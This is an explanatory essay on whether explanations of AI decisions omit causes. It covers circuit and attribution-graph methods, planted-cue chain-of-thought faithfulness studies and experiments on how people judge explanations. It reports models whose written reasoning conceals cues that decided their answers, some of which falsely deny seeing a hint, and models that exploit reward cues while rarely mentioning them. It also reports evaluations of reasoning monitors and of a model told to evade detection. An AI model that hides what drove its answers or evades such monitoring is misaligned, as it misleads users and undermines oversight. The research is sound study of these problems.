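Mathematicians have proved that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path from the baseline in advance. Experiments don't necessarily settle which method to use either. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared integrated gradients with two other methods on neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Changing the highest-scoring item altered the network's decision about equally often for all three methods, but the methods disagreed about which group of features mattered most.

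### Predicting the output from the explanation

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use "completeness" for how well someone could recover a model's predictions from the explanation alone. Their explanations consist of concepts, such as an animal's head in a photograph. Each concept corresponds to a pattern in the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The researchers train a small second network to reconstruct the activations from the concepts, pass the result through the model's remaining layers, and measure how often the answer is correct. The completeness score is:

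(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)

If the full model is right 90 per cent of the time, guessing 50 per cent and the concepts alone 80 per cent, the score is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75.

This measure can detect a missing cause even when the causes interact. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, the output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. If one concept is left out, the others predict the output no better than chance, so the score drops from 1 to 0.

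But information can help recover an output without having caused it. Suppose a neural version of the sepsis tool encodes that a patient is in intensive care, but its later layers don't use this. If nearly every intensive-care patient has an antibiotic order, the second network can learn to reconstruct the order from the patient's location. "Intensive care" would then help predict the warnings and get a high score, even though changing a patient's location would have no effect on her warning.

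The formula also compares overall accuracies, not individual answers. Predictions from the concepts and from the full model could each be correct for 90 per cent of patients but wrong for different ones, and the score would still be 1.

A catalogue of explanation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes an alternative test by Dasgupta and colleagues that finds other cases with the same explanation and counts how many had the same output. If the ward's records included patients who had a fever and a fast pulse but no antibiotic order, this test would show that "fever and fast pulse" doesn't explain the warning, because those patients got no warning. If doctors had ordered antibiotics for everyone with those signs, the explanation would get a perfect score, but an engineer could still show that it leaves out the order by deleting the order from a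 copy of one record.

### Circuits and backup circuits

Some researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, instead of scoring inputs or concepts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". They traced this ability to a set of attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another.

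To test a circuit C, they knocked out everything else in the model M and measured F(C), how strongly the circuit preferred the right name to the wrong one. They proposed three criteria, in which K is any set of parts taken from the circuit:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every K, so the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same parts.
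- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit, there is some K without v for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large, so every part makes a difference in some situation.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect backup circuits. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough for the task, like the inputs of the second function above. A researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful circuit. But if she removes it, her explanation has nothing left, while the model still performs the task using the other circuit.

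Similarly, when Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads in GPT-2 that mainly supplied the right name, performance fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to their circuit, which then achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. They could not fully test whether the circuit was complete, because each extra head doubles the number of sets to remove. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups of similar heads, suggested that it was complete. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the model's original preference of 3.56 for the right name.

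This kind of completeness is stricter than the working definition in one respect. If either of two circuits is enough to produce the output, naming one gives a sufficient cause, but someone who wants to stop the behaviour has to know about both. This kind of completeness is also looser in another respect, because it tests only which parts belong to the circuit. An account that names the right heads but is wrong about what they do would pass.

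*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also examines how the parts combine. It uses two interventions, which correspond to the last two rows of the table above. Noising damages a part during a normal run, and denoising repairs a part during a damaged one. If both parts are needed, damaging either one changes the output, but repairing only one doesn't help. If either part is enough, damaging only one doesn't change the output, but repairing either one restores it. If their effects add up, both interventions change the output. A researcher who uses both interventions can therefore tell how the parts combine, which the scores of 0.5 and 0.5 don't show.

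### Attribution graphs and their gaps

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for drawing a causal graph, called an attribution graph, of how a language model arrives at one word. The method replaces some of the model's layers with a trained substitute made of up to 30 million features. Many of these respond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital". The graph's nodes are the words of the prompt, the features active on it and the possible outputs. The arrows show how much each node contributes to the next.

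One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, which ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output. When the researchers suppressed the features for one of these words in the original model, the features for its first letter weakened, as expected from the graph.

The replacement doesn't reproduce the original layers exactly, so the researchers add error nodes to make up the difference. Two scores measure how much depends on these error nodes. The completeness score is the share of input to all nodes that comes from features or words rather than errors, weighted toward nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score counts only influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node.

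For example, a chain might run from a word through two features to the output, with each feature and the output getting 90 per cent of its input from the step before and 10 per cent from an error node. The completeness score would be 0.9, but the replacement score would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The replacement score is closer to causal completeness because a gap at any step lowers the score for the whole chain.

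In one representative comparison, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. An older design, which uses a separate replacement for each layer, had almost the same completeness score (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37. The older design tends to produce longer paths, which leave more places for errors to enter.

An error node affects other nodes, but the graph shows no cause for it, so tracing has to stop there. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in garbled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

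The graphs also omit some causes without lowering either score. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. In one example, the model answered B, 1945, to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A graph with no error nodes could have the same gap.

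The graphs also show only active features. In their work on false answers, the researchers found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognises a name. If it suppresses them by mistake, it may make up an answer. The inactive features are then part of the cause, just as a failure to act can be part of the cause of an accident, but they don't appear in the graph unless someone thinks to add them.

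Even a graph without gaps would describe the replacement model, which may work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same changes to both. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, their changes usually had the expected effects, which is better evidence for those particular links than a high score for the whole graph.

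People can't read a graph with thousands of nodes, so the researchers prune it, which removes more causes. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Pruning at the default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70.

Newer replacements don't remove these gaps. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. Those scores are for GPT-2 and a small Llama model, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved both scores on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, by allowing more features in the layers that are hardest to imitate. Averaged over all 36 layers, the replacement still failed to account for 27 per cent of the variation in the outputs it was imitating.

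### How stable are these measurements?

Two researchers looking for the same circuit in the same model may find different parts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that match verbs to their subjects, so that "the book on the table" takes a singular verb. The circuits they found fell into two groups by sentence structure. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can test every way of phrasing the task.

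That conclusion assumes that different circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by extracting 75 circuits from five small models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied words were. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but each worked about as well on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99 per cent of their performance. Many of the differences between circuits were apparently side effects of the search used to find them.

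These results don't refute Wu and colleagues, who varied the structure of the sentences rather than the words, but they do make a lack of overlap weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A better test is to run the circuit from one kind of sentence on the other kind, provided it works on its own kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran many such tests and found that circuits don't always work even on the kind of data they came from. For circuits from one popular search method, four of 59 results on that kind of data were no better than knocking out the whole model.

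Faithfulness scores also depend on how much of the model the researcher leaves running. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Mistakes about the links between parts can go unnoticed when the parts themselves are right, as with the agents that diagnosed planted faults.

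Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, question whether the scores identify the better circuit. Knocking out the rest of a model also changes the signals that the circuit receives, so a circuit may score well because it works with these artificial signals. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits by how often each gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts. Depending on the search method, the circuit that matched the model less often had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs.

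Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the score compares probabilities and the check compares final answers. The check also ran the circuits with the rest of the model knocked out, so it doesn't independently show how they work in normal use. The best evidence that the artificial signals matter comes from an intervention in which Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs that the score kept ranking wrongly and restored some of the model's normal signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them. Because they selected these pairs, the result shows that artificial signals can cause wrong rankings but not how often they do.

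A more demanding test is to search for the combination of removals that most damages the explanation, as Wang and colleagues did in 2022. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared graphs that had to survive such attacks with graphs that didn't, for example to explain why a model continues "The princess lost" with "her". The others were much smaller and often looked easy to interpret, but they misrepresented the computation, so a reader who judged by clarity would probably have chosen the wrong graphs.

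### Causes outside the network

All these methods take the trained network and its input as given. That is enough for some purposes, but the reasons for a bad output may lie in how the network was trained or where the input came from.

The reasons a model relies on a feature may lie in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The score correctly identifies the word that influenced the prediction. Presumably the training questions about people called Charles happened to need yes/no answers, but someone would have to read them to confirm this. Yeh and colleagues mention a separate family of methods that traces a model's decisions to earlier examples instead of to parts of the input.

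Design choices can matter too. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The scores prompted them to investigate, but they found the explanation in the network's design, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Wang and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that GPT-2's backup heads also result from a design choice. GPT-2's developers used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and may have led the model to compensate for missing parts.

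Measurements on the model also can't show whether its input was correct. If a nurse had entered another patient's temperature by mistake, an engineer's account of the sepsis warning would be just as complete. To find the error, someone would have to take the patient's temperature again.

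## Measurements on the model: do its stated reasons leave out causes?

Few people who use an AI tool could draw an attribution graph of it, but anyone can read the reasons it gives. Many language models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call a model a reasoning model if its developers trained it to write a long one. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. But the model also has the prompt to work from when it produces the answer, so something in the prompt can affect the answer by two routes:

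- prompt → written reasoning → answer
- prompt → answer

A cause that affects the model's answer without going through its written reasoning may leave no trace in that reasoning. Even a cause that acts through the reasoning can change what the model writes without being mentioned.

### Planting a cue

To test whether a model's stated reasons leave out causes, researchers add a cue to a question, much as engineers plant faults. They see whether the answer changes, then check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

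Take an invented exam question. A patient on steroids has a high white cell count but no fever, and the model has to choose the likeliest cause: (A) a bacterial infection, (B) the steroids, (C) leukaemia or (D) dehydration. The test has four steps, which Young (2026) sets out in *Lie to Me*:

1. The experimenter asks the question without a cue, and the model chooses B.
2. She asks it again and adds that a Stanford professor of medicine believes the answer is C.
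3. The model now chooses C. Its answer has changed to the one in the cue, so she counts the cue as an influence.
4. She reads the new reasoning. It states that leukaemia often raises the white cell count, that patients with leukaemia don't always have a fever, and that C is therefore the best answer.

The two medical statements are true, but the reasoning doesn't mention the professor's opinion. Without that opinion the model would have chosen B, so the opinion is a contributing factor in its answer. A doctor who read only the reasoning would think the model had chosen C on the medical evidence alone.

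The mention rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue. If a cue changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the rate is 25 per cent. Answers that didn't change don't count, because there was no influence to report.

This rate measures omissions, although researchers usually call it "faithfulness". Some models also make false statements about the cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, even though a hint had changed its answer.

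The third step may count some answers as influenced by the cue when they changed for another reason. Young ran each question only once without a cue, and a model that is unsure of its answer may change it after almost any change to the prompt.

### How often the reasoning mentions the cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert shifted the models' answers, although the written explanations never mentioned these cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) later found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models but still left out many.

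Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Further training that rewarded correct results raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When a model learned in training to exploit cues for reward, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

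Young then used the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The cues changed 10,276 answers to 498 exam questions, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted its rate poorly.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's test. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. If so, the score depends partly on the cues, the model version and the judge's criteria.

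The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. His alternative method accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase pointing to the cue, such as "professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, Claude judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrases first (%) |
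|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer that the grading software expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

(The sixth cue, which moved a wrong answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.)

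The professor's opinion shows the largest difference. The reasoning nearly always mentioned it, but in almost half the cases Claude judged that the argument didn't depend on it. For example, a model could write that a professor favours C, discuss white cells, and conclude that C is right. The reader would then know about the professor's opinion but not that it had changed the answer.

People often see less than the full reasoning. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words from the cues, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. The difference is only approximate, because the words can appear in the reasoning just because the model has restated the question. But someone who reads only the answer will miss most of these cues.

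### Cues in emails and search results

An AI agent also gets information from emails, documents and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of a cue affects how openly a model uses it. They asked 15 open-weight models, including several large ones from 2026, about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue in either the user's message or the result of a tool call revealed the user's leanings. Some cues were plain summaries, while others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

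They also checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter standard than a mention. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the same cue, word for word, came from a tool result instead of the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from user message to tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

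Gema and colleagues then measured how often an answer followed the preference without any record of that decision:

unrecorded following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those record the decision, then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent, of all answers follow the preference without recording the decision. For every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool.

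These figures probably include some answers that the cue didn't influence. Gema and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but each question has just two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by chance. If cues from tools have less influence, a larger share of the matching answers will be chance matches, in which the model made no decision to follow the cue and so had none to record. That could explain part of the difference.

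Telling the models to name their sources didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two sources for seven models and widened it for four. In some cases the gap narrowed mainly because the models had become less open about cues in the user's message.

The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the written reasoning as well as the question and answer raised its score by no more than 0.02 when the cue came from the user, and had no detectable effect when the cue came from a tool. The reasoning raised the score of a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, by about 0.02 in every condition.

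### Causes nobody planted

A planted-cue test can find an omission only if the experimenter has thought of the missing cause. If the reasoning about the steroid patient does acknowledge the professor, the model passes, but its answer may also have depended on the order of the options, the patient's sex, or a similar question in its training data. The experimenter didn't vary any of these, so the test can't show whether the reasoning should have mentioned them.

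A pass therefore shows only that the reasoning includes one contributing factor, not that the factors it gives are jointly sufficient. The experimenter could also test the order of the options and the patient's sex, but she could never test every possible factor.

Results for one kind of cue are also a poor guide to results for another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An experimenter who planted only harmful hints would have concluded that the model reports nearly everything that influences it.

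### Does the text contain enough to reach the answer?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes another approach, which needs no planted cause. A language model scores the written reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

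The instructions to the scoring model include a question about a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. The longest side is 5.

| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same argument in German to an English speaker | 0 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| States only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
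| Contains only gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Coverage is close to the requirement that a causally complete explanation skip no step, but it concerns the steps in an argument, which may or may not be the causes of the model's answer.

Emmons and colleagues checked the scoring by removing an important step or some of the paragraphs from good reasoning, and coverage fell. They then scored five models on difficult problems in subjects such as mathematics and science, using only problems that the model had solved. Average coverage ranged from 95.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the scoring, but the results were similar with a different Gemini model as scorer. In the few low-scoring cases, Qwen3 had apparently guessed at a crucial step or claimed to remember it from a textbook.

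DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.1 per cent for coverage, although it left out many of the planted cues in the other experiments. Both results can be true because a text can contain enough information to reach an answer without having produced that answer.

Suppose the model, on its own, wrongly attributes the patient's high white cell count to an infection. The professor then correctly suggests that the steroids caused it. The model changes its answer and writes that steroids raise the white cell count and that the patient has no fever. This argument could get full marks for coverage, but it leaves out the professor's suggestion, without which the model would have given a different answer. The reader would think the model had solved the problem on its own, and might trust it too much on the next one.

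In one of Emmons and colleagues' own examples, the model writes out a correct calculation that the third side of a triangle is 5, then rejects it in favour of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and arrives at 2.92. Its final answer is nevertheless 5. The text gets full marks because a reader can inspect all the correct steps, which is what the researchers want to measure. But the text concludes with 2.92, so it doesn't explain why the model answered 5.

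Emmons and colleagues say that coverage is not a measure of faithfulness, which they think nobody can yet measure directly. They chose difficult problems because earlier work suggests that a model can't solve them without writing out its reasoning. If that is right, the written steps probably contributed to the answers, though the coverage score doesn't test this.

### Deleting and altering steps

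Researchers have to change the written steps to find out whether those steps affected the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, and then checked whether the answer changed. Young reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task.

The newer *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's likely answer changes as its reasoning gets longer. It found that the model typically switches from temporary guesses to a stable answer well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step. The remaining steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of performance. A convincing check near the end of the reasoning may therefore have had no influence on the answer.

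Readers also cannot reliably recognise the important steps from their wording. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines a geometry solution in which a model makes two similar remarks questioning its own work. The researchers restarted the model many times from each point in the text and recorded how often it reached its original answer. One remark raised the probability of that answer by 0.42, while the other made little difference.

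Changing a single reasoning step often has little effect. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers replaced one type of step with text of the same length from another problem. The share of correct answers fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing other steps lowered it by about 2 points.

Much of the text may still matter to the answer, even if changing any single step has little effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also reports weak effects from changing one step at a time, and attributes them to redundancy. When an important step is missing, the model can often recover the answer from the others, just as the forest in the two-arsonist example still burns if one match is removed.

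A model that can continue writing after a step is corrupted may also repair the damage. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), researchers corrupted one step and had the model rewrite everything after it. They scored each step by how likely corrupting it was to turn a successful solution into a failure. After they removed the dispensable steps, the average score of the rest rose from 0.41 to 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. They tried this on only ten questions, but the result suggests that a long text can contain a much shorter one in which nearly every step matters.

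A more precise test changes a step so that it should lead to a particular new answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested small models this way, using lists of facts about made-up names. For example, a question might ask for the teacher of Dax's teacher. If the list gives Grunkum as Dax's teacher and Velp as Grunkum's, the model writes "Grunkum" as its first step and answers "Velp". The experimenter then replaces "Grunkum" with "Torv", whose teacher is Silm. If the answer depends on that step, it should change to "Silm", whereas a model that was merely confused could give any name.

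With Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2 per cent of cases. But the model can read the edited text, so this shows how it responds to a changed step, not necessarily how it reached its original answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore ran a second test, in which they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run in which it had written the other name. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when they put the same activations in a random place.

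They conclude that editing text overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps. Some of the difference may instead come from the limits of their method. When they used it to change the fact in the prompt that the model needed to solve the problem, the model gave the predicted answer in only 83 per cent of cases.

The size of the model mattered too. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 68 per cent on two-step problems to 30 per cent on six-step ones. For Qwen3-4B, it stayed between 75 and 79 per cent. We can't assume that these figures apply to medical advice or to much larger models, because looking up names in a list is an unusually simple kind of reasoning.

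### Does it matter if a cause goes unmentioned?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers conclude too much when a model's stated reasoning omits a cue. They say it is unreasonable to expect the text to include every influence, because a model's computation is spread over many parts of the network and any readable account of it has to leave things out.

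They also show that reasoning can be part of the cause even when it doesn't mention the cue. They separate the two routes from the prompt to the answer by mixing parts of different runs. Let r₀ be the reasoning the model writes without the cue and r₁ the reasoning it writes with the cue, and let p be the probability of the answer that the cue suggests. Averaged over many questions:

direct effect = p(cue, r₀) − p(no cue, r₀)

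indirect effect = p(no cue, r₁) − p(no cue, r₀)

Suppose the model answers "leukaemia" to the exam question with probability 0.05 when it has no cue and uses its original reasoning. Adding the professor's opinion without changing the reasoning raises the probability to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the opinion but keeping the reasoning the model wrote after reading it gives 0.65, so the indirect effect is 0.60. In this invented case, most of the professor's influence passes through reasoning that never mentions him.

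Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor's opinion in all three small models in their main experiment, on all three sets of questions. This supports their claim that such reasoning can be faithful but incomplete, like the account of the patient's illness that starts with the infection and leaves out the catheter.

Their other main argument is weaker. They had each model write many explanations for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group mentioned the cue. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, this chance was close to 90 per cent in groups of 16. But if the explanations are independent, a mention rate of 13 per cent is enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. At that rate, a doctor who gets one explanation would have an 87 per cent chance of not learning about the professor. The chance stayed below 50 per cent for the other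 two small models, and extra attempts made little difference to any of the three models for the other two kinds of cue.

The model that judged these explanations was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the cue mentions it reported were real, and the false ones add up over 16 attempts. It found only 31 per cent of the real mentions, so some explanations it classed as silent must have mentioned the cue. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only explanations that contained no words from the cue, their conclusions held.

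A missing cue doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful, and many omissions are harmless. But the planted-cue tests count only cases in which the answer changed to match the cue, so apart from chance changes, the cue decided the answer in those cases.

Whether the omission does harm depends on what the reader needs to know. If the professor is a real expert, following his advice may be sensible. But if the doctor has already heard that advice from him, she may mistake the model's answer for a second opinion, as with the sepsis warning, and she can't judge whether his influence is harmless if she doesn't know about it.

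A better argument for relying on written reasoning is that a hint is unusually easy to use without writing anything down, because the model only has to copy an answer. Emmons and colleagues argue that a long plan or a difficult calculation may be impossible without written steps. The written reasoning could therefore leave out a hint such as a professor's opinion and still reveal most of a complicated plan.

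### Developers' statements about newer models

Written reasoning may become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning leaves out in ordinary use. OpenAI calls preserving this monitoring a core goal of its research, but adds that developers also need ways to check models without relying on their written reasoning.

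Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, in which signals pass through the same layers of the network repeatedly. They feared that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

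If a model did all its reasoning internally, researchers could still detect that a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, had changed its answer, because that part of the test only compares answers with and without the cue. But they would have no written steps to score or alter, and a doctor would have none to read.

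## Experiments with people: judging explanations and catching wrong advice

An engineer who doubts an explanation can delete an input and run the tool again, but a doctor usually has only the explanation, her own knowledge and a few minutes. The danger is lower if she notices when an explanation is incomplete, and if the explanation helps her reject wrong advice. Experimenters have tested both, mostly in separate studies.

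### Why a chain seems complete

Korman and Khemlani asked people to imagine that they were teachers marking students' explanations of an event. The events involved invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo, so participants had no knowledge of their own to draw on. They rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). In the second of two experiments, 50 people rated explanations of an event C, all of them two sentences long:

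| Structure | Explanation of C | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | A causes B. B causes C. | 3.26 |
| Two causes of one effect | A causes C. B causes C. | 2.83 |
| Two effects of one cause | A causes B. A causes C. | 2.64 |

The chain scored reliably higher than two causes (p = 0.04) and two effects (p = 0.001). Korman and Khemlani think this is because people understand an explanation by picturing a possible situation. A chain fits into one picture, but with two separate causes people have to picture A causing C and then B causing C, and the explanation feels unfinished.

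The low rating for two effects isn't surprising, since a careful teacher would mark that explanation down. The students had to explain C, and B is only a side effect, so the explanation gives C a single cause and doesn't describe how that cause produced C.

The rating for two causes is more worrying. Suppose one account of the ward patient's illness is that the catheter let bacteria into her urine and the bacteria infected her blood. Another is that bacteria and steroids both caused the infection. If the result carries over, people will tend to find the first account, a single causal chain, more complete, although it leaves out the steroids.

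The effect may depend on the wording, however. "A causes C" and "B causes C" could mean that either cause is enough, as when either match can burn down the forest, but the patient's infection needed both. Under Korman and Khemlani's theory, "bacteria and steroids together caused the infection" should require only one picture and so seem as complete as a chain, but they didn't test that wording. The difference was also modest, at 0.43 points, and even the chains scored only a little above the middle of the scale.

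Their first experiment, with 51 people, also included one-sentence chains (A causes C). These scored 2.71, while two-sentence chains scored 3.56. People may have noticed that the shorter version skipped the step in between, or they may have assumed that a longer explanation was more complete. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because adding the step also added a sentence. With the one-sentence chains included, chains did not score reliably higher than the other structures (3.13 against 2.93, p = 0.13).

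People may value additional causes more when they know something about the subject. Korman and Khemlani cite a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues, in which people rated everyday explanations. The less complete an explanation seemed, the worse people judged it (r = −0.65). The study also found that people preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, a Psychonomic Society commentary, describes such results as unsurprising because several arguments may make a stronger case than one. These results don't necessarily conflict with the Zindo experiments. A reader who knows that steroids weaken the body's defences can combine steroids and bacteria into one explanation, but nobody knows how a Zindo's valve and pump work together.

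### Breaks that show and omissions that don't

People can often spot a break in a causal chain. *Explanatory Completeness* describes three experiments in which participants read chains of events and chose questions about the links. Some chains had breaks, and participants detected them. *New theory on explanatory completeness* summarises Korman and Khemlani's later work, which used descriptions such as "A causes X and B causes C", where nothing connects X to B. Participants again preferred descriptions without such a gap when assessing completeness.

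Readers can see these breaks because the text mentions the events on both sides. Many omissions that matter in practice leave no visible gap. "The infection made her kidneys fail" reads smoothly without the widened blood vessels, and so does an account that never mentions steroids. To notice that the steroids are missing, a reader has to ask whether the listed causes would have been enough, and answering that takes some medical knowledge.

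Ordinary explanations don't train people to ask this question. Tim Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people rarely expect to hear every cause. They pick one or two, favouring unusual events and deliberate actions over conditions that were already there. They also tend to explain why one thing happened instead of another. For example, a patient who has a catheter and takes steroids might become ill. The steroids explain why she became ill when the man in the next bed, who also has a catheter, did not. The catheter explains why she became ill this week, when she was already taking steroids before. Each answer suits its question but leaves out a cause that a doctor should deal with.

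This habit saves time, and conversation depends on it. But it also makes a screen that lists two reasons look normal, even if the tool used a third.

The person who selects the reasons may have something to hide. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. The explanation can be true, and she can't tell from the text that the bank left anything out.

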